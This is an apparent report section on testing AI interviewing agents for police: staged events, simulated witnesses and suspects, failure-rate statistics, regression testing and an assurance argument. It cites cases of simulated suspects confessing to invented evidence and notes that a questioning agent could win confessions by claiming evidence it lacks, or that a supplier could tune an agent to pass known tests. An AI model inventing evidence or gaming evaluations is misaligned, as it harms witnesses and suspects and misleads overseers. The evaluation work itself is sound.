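An engineer can't tell a court why an agent used the word "strangling" at a particular moment, but could say how often the agent suggested an accusation in tests. Such figures are hard to get because, after a real assault outside a pub, nobody has a complete and certain account of what happened against which to count the agent's mistakes. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which tests how well models combine investigative records, avoids this problem by using made-up events. It simulates the activities of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and derives vehicle, phone and bank records from them, so the testers know the truth behind every record.

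Interviews can be tested with a staged event, because the testers know what happened and can check each account against it. If volunteers watch actors have a fight in which there is no bottle, any bottle in their accounts is an error. The experiments on chatbots and memory could count false details in this way.

Testers know what happened in an incident they staged, but there can be more than one correct way to summarize it. One officer may want the summary of a fight to begin with the shoving and another with the punch. Testers can therefore agree in advance which facts every summary must contain and score only those. Staged tests are also unlikely to reveal rare failures, so an agent that misses one suspect in a thousand will probably pass any test of ordinary size.

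### A workshop on four police uses

In November 2025, the research project PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop on how to test language models for policing. Participants from police forces, government, companies and universities also tried out systems for four tasks:

- translating and transcribing a foreign-language audio file from a suspect's phone
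- transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim
- summarising body-worn video of a public order incident
- summarising case files for an officer who takes over an investigation

*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, a May 2026 policy brief by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports what workshop participants said but gives no error rates for the four systems it covers. None of these systems questions anyone, so the workshop is more relevant to recording and drafting than to interviewing.

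Participants distrusted accuracy percentages. One pointed out that the 5% missing from a transcript could determine whether it contains a confession, while a transcript that is only 80% accurate might just lack the ums and ahs. The brief therefore recommends weighting errors by the harm they could do. Suppose one tool makes 50 trivial errors, and another makes 10 trivial errors and adds an admission that was never made. If a trivial error counts as 1 and a false admission as 100, the tools score 50 and 110, so the second is worse despite making fewer errors. For video summaries, participants preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because a narrative can lead readers to infer things that aren't in the recording.

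The brief makes 20 recommendations. It says police forces should define success before they adopt a tool, and compare its work with that of experienced officers. They should try it on less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting, before using it for sexual offences, and tell people when AI handles their data. The testers should include prosecutors, outside experts and people from affected communities. One concern at the workshop was that evaluators might sabotage a tool to protect their jobs. The brief also warns that saved time does not prove success, since officers may be faster only because they accept the output uncritically.

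Ogbonna and colleagues want forces to test with real police data wherever possible, because clean artificial data can hide problems with accents, shouting and background noise. Real recordings are a good test of transcription because people can replay them until they agree on the words. To find out whether an agent's questions led a witness to report something that never happened, testers still need a staged event, so that they know what actually happened.

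### Five stages of testing

A questioning agent could go through five stages, each of which covers some of the gaps left by the one before.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cases | Whether the agent takes the required steps and stops when it must | How people react to its questions |
| Simulated interviewees | How it copes with long, unpredictable conversations | Whether it would mislead or upset real people |
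| Volunteers who saw a staged event | How accurate their accounts are, and what they remember later | The effects of fear or a stake in the case, and most rare failures |
| Supervised use on minor matters | Whether it works with real callers, bad phone lines and police paperwork | Whether the accounts are true, or how it would do in serious cases |
| Monitoring | New faults, changes after updates and effects on cases | Errors that nobody looks for |

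The early stages of testing cost the least, so testers should try to find most of the faults there. In a scripted case, the tester loads a conversation up to a certain point, adds an answer such as "I'd just sent a text when I hit him", and checks what the agent does next. The script can't cover a complete dialogue because the agent may ask something its author didn't expect. Testers can score longer conversations for procedural fidelity and completeness from the transcript.

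### When a model plays the witness

Testers can run thousands of interviews overnight with simulated witnesses. The best evidence that the results carry over to people comes from ordinary research interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, including SparkMe, on 450 people and on simulated participants. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. Each simulated participant had 200 generated memories and set levels of traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose.

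Across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. The simulation also revealed that some interviewers kept repeating a question until the participant complained, which happened with people too. But a high correlation only means that interviewers who did better in simulation also tended to do better with people. The counts can still differ, and a police force needs to know how many leading questions real witnesses will hear.

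Real people also hid their discomfort more than simulated participants did. They often said nothing to the interviewer and reported the question or left a note afterwards, whereas simulated participants said they didn't want to talk about it, which prompted the interviewer to move on. An agent tested only in simulation would therefore look more considerate than it is. Ivey and colleagues also left out hostile and impaired interviewees, whom police often question.

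Other comparisons suggest that simulated people are too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 models that played customers of an airline or a shop. The models cooperated more, gave their information all at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so the customer service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), simulators fail to represent people who gradually become less willing to continue. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

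Suppose an agent covers 95% of the required matters with willing witnesses and 60% with reluctant ones, and a fifth of real witnesses are reluctant. Its average coverage with real witnesses would be 88%. A simulation with only willing witnesses would produce a score of 95% and would not reveal that the agent covers much less with reluctant ones.

#### Suspects who confess too easily

Simulated suspects can be too stubborn or too compliant. In *Using large language model based AI suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) built two of them with GPT-3.5 to train interviewers. Both played liars who were supposed to deny or leave out incriminating facts until the interviewer presented strong evidence, such as CCTV footage, and then admit them. In a check against earlier interviews, one suspect, Charlie, made 19 of the 32 admissions that the rules required. The other, Simon, made 15 of 16, but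 also made an admission in 7 of the 52 cases where he should have made none.

The simulated suspects were still useful for practice. Interviewers who had trained with them correctly judged 88.5% of the time whether a human mock suspect was lying, compared with 61.5% for interviewers who had received only instructions. With 26 interviewers in each group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A trainee can learn from a simulated suspect that sometimes breaks the rules, but if a test counts the admissions an agent obtains, the score will depend partly on which simulated suspect it questioned, Charlie or Simon.

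A detective game shows more clearly how compliance can distort a test. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026), 33 players questioned a guilty kidnapper played by Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. In the version that relied on the model alone, ten players obtained a full confession within 20 minutes. One of them told the suspect that police could track a GPS device belonging to a man called Abel. The story contained no such device, but the suspect confessed and admitted in the same reply that he had made Abel up. Another player announced that the suspect's lawyer had arrived, then wrote as the lawyer and advised the suspect to confess because of footage that was also invented.

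In the other version, software controlled which facts the suspect could reveal, and no player got a confession. But the software allowed a confession only after a fourth phase of the game, which nobody completed in the time available, so we can learn little from this result about how well the suspect resisted pressure.

If a police force tested a questioning agent on the unrestricted suspect, an agent that invented evidence could get more confessions than an honest one, and every confession would count as correct because the suspect was guilty. With the restricted suspect, the same agent would look harmless. Testers should therefore score what the agent does, and fail it if it claims to have evidence that isn't in the file, whether or not the suspect gives in. The test should also include innocent suspects, which the game did not have.

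A developer can make simulated witnesses more difficult. WitnessSim, which Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, designed for lawyers practising depositions (questioning under oath before a trial), plays ten types of witness, including combative, nervous and overprepared ones. Each question causes the witness stress according to a formula:

stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity of the topic + 0.2 if the question is leading

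Lawyers who compared WitnessSim's testimony with real testimony did not consistently prefer either. But the developers chose the 0.2 value themselves, so using WitnessSim to measure the effect of leading questions would partly measure their assumption. It is better suited to testing whether an agent stays polite and follows its procedure when a witness is hostile.

### How many interviews are enough

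Suppose an agent completes 300 test interviews without a serious failure, such as continuing to question a driver who has just admitted texting. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

About one in twenty agents with a 1% failure rate would pass this test. The result therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true rate of about 1%. If police used the agent for 20,000 interviews a year, that would mean 200 serious failures. A convenient approximation is:

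highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of interviews without a failure

Testers need about 3,000 interviews without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 interviews raises that limit to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the interviews are independent and resemble real use. If testers run 30 scripted witnesses ten times each, they have 300 interviews but may learn little more about witnesses in general than they would from 30, for which the limit is about 10%. The same limit applies to any group with only 30 members in a test of 300 witnesses, such as people with a strong regional accent.

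#### Repeating the same case

It is still worth running the same case many times, because an agent that handles it correctly once may fail the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks that most people can do, in groups of four similar versions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to get all four versions right four times each, they succeeded about 86% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model always got wrong, and the rest from tasks it got right only sometimes.

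Kelly and colleagues selected tasks that at least one model had failed, and more than half involved images, so these percentages don't apply to interviews. Testers could still use the same method: have the driver say "I'd just sent a text", "I might have looked at my phone" and "I only glanced down for a second", run each version several times, and pass the agent only if it stops every time. Trying several wordings is important because, when the better models failed a group of tasks, they usually got only one of its four versions wrong.

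#### Testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the model version and settings that were tested. When Kelly and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra reason less before answering, its score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. They also had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to a newer model. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash could therefore have changed without the police changing anything.

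After any change to the model, the prompt or the settings, testers should run the scripted and simulated cases on both versions and look for cases that got worse. The average result can hide these, since an update may fix ten minor faults and introduce one serious one. Testers should also keep some cases secret from the supplier, so it can't adjust the agent to pass them. If the agent's questions have changed noticeably, the earlier experiment with volunteers no longer shows how they affect memory, and testers should run at least a smaller one.

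### From test cases to real ones

A tool that works well on one kind of material may not work on another. Essex Police and Kent Police have been testing Axon's Draft One on simple arrest statements by officers and on reviews of digital material, but not in live cases. By June 2026, 82 testers had worked with 560 AI-generated reports. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2026) advised that using the tool for victim and witness statements would require further targeted testing and additional safeguards.

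That is sensible advice, because officers can check a draft about their own arrest against memory, but not one about a crime they didn't see.

The forces also had Draft One write reports on 20 old cases. They found no hallucinations, but with only 20 cases the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The more informative finding was that the reports left out exhibit references and information about victims and witnesses when nobody had stated them explicitly in the audio.

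The committee recommended dip sampling, in which an officer who wasn't involved reviews the original video and then assesses the report. It also wanted the forces to record how often officers edit drafts and how often the AI misses something. It suggested that officers use the tool in alternate months, which would keep them in practice and let the forces compare months with and without it, although months can differ for other reasons. Mackenzie Jorgensen belongs to the committee and co-wrote the PROBabLE Futures brief, so the two sets of advice are not entirely independent.

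Small random samples usually miss rare failures. If 1% of an agent's interviews contain a serious failure and a reviewer listens to 20 a month, the reviewer has an 18% chance of finding one in a given month and would need 15 months to reach a 95% chance. A police force should therefore also review the riskiest interviews, such as those that ended early, led to a complaint or mentioned driving. It still needs the random sample to estimate how common failures are overall.

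The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* sets out a plan for testing CoPA, an assistant that gives officers guidance from official sources. The plan covers accuracy, costs and implementation in two police forces, with an emphasis on productivity. That emphasis would be risky for a questioning agent, which can save time by ending interviews too soon, so monitoring should not focus mainly on time.

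### What to compare the agent with

Milne and May argue that AI should meet the scientific standards of investigative interviewing, which researchers took decades to develop and test. In their view, police are adopting these tools quickly and without acceptable standards. They point out that nobody knows whether distortions compound as an account passes through several AI tools. Any effect on jurors will appear only in court, long after the interviews.

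Studies of real interviews have found that human interviewers often don't meet these standards either. Milne and May blame the gap between research and police practice partly on time pressure and institutional culture, which a new training course won't change. If an agent asks better questions than a hurried constable, refusing to use it until it is perfect means witnesses will keep getting the constable's worse questions in the meantime.

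An agent should be compared with what would really happen otherwise, which may be a call from an officer, a form or no interview at all. This comparison still needs standards, because without them nobody could tell whether the agent or the officer asks better questions. Even no interview can be better than a suggestive one, and doing better than a hurried constable isn't enough if there is a safer alternative. Goldsmiths' *Academic collab brings proven scientific technique to unlock crime cases* announces that the Self-Administered Interview is now available to UK police forces through an online evidence platform. An agent that can't do better than this form would be hard to justify.

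### An assurance argument for one use

Suppose a police force wants an agent to interview witnesses by phone about a collision in which nobody was hurt. In an assurance argument, the force would set out its claims about the agent, the evidence for each claim, and what would make it stop using the agent.

The main claim could be that the agent takes a first account from adult bystanders by phone at least as well as an officer would. This claim would not cover drivers, children, injured people or anyone speaking a language that the force hasn't tested. The agent must hand over the call if the caller belongs to one of these groups, becomes distressed or asks for a person.

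| Claim | Evidence before launch | When to suspend the service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hands over callers it shouldn't question | 3,000 varied scripted calls without a failure | It keeps questioning someone who has said they were driving |
| It doesn't suggest details | Two people label every question in 300 interviews about a filmed collision | It suggests who caused a collision |
| Its accounts are as accurate and complete as an officer's | Volunteers randomly assigned to the agent, an officer or the Self-Administered Interview, and questioned again a week later | Its accounts conflict with camera footage more often than those taken by officers |
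| The statement matches the call | Reviewers compare the statements with the recordings | A witness has signed a statement with a material error |
| It works for different kinds of callers | Separate results by age, accent and phone quality, with enough callers in each group | Corrections or complaints rise sharply in one group |
| The system in use is the one the force tested | A fixed version and complete logs | The supplier changes the model, prompt or settings without notice |

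The numbers are only examples, and a force should set its own before it sees any results. Suspending the service means sending calls to officers until someone has found and fixed the cause. Whoever decides whether to suspend it should be outside the project and have no stake in its success.

The claim about accuracy has the weakest support, because the volunteers have nothing at stake and supervised use normally can't show whether an account is true. The force could therefore begin with collisions caught on dashcam or CCTV, keep the footage from the agent and the witness until the account is complete, and then compare the account with the footage.
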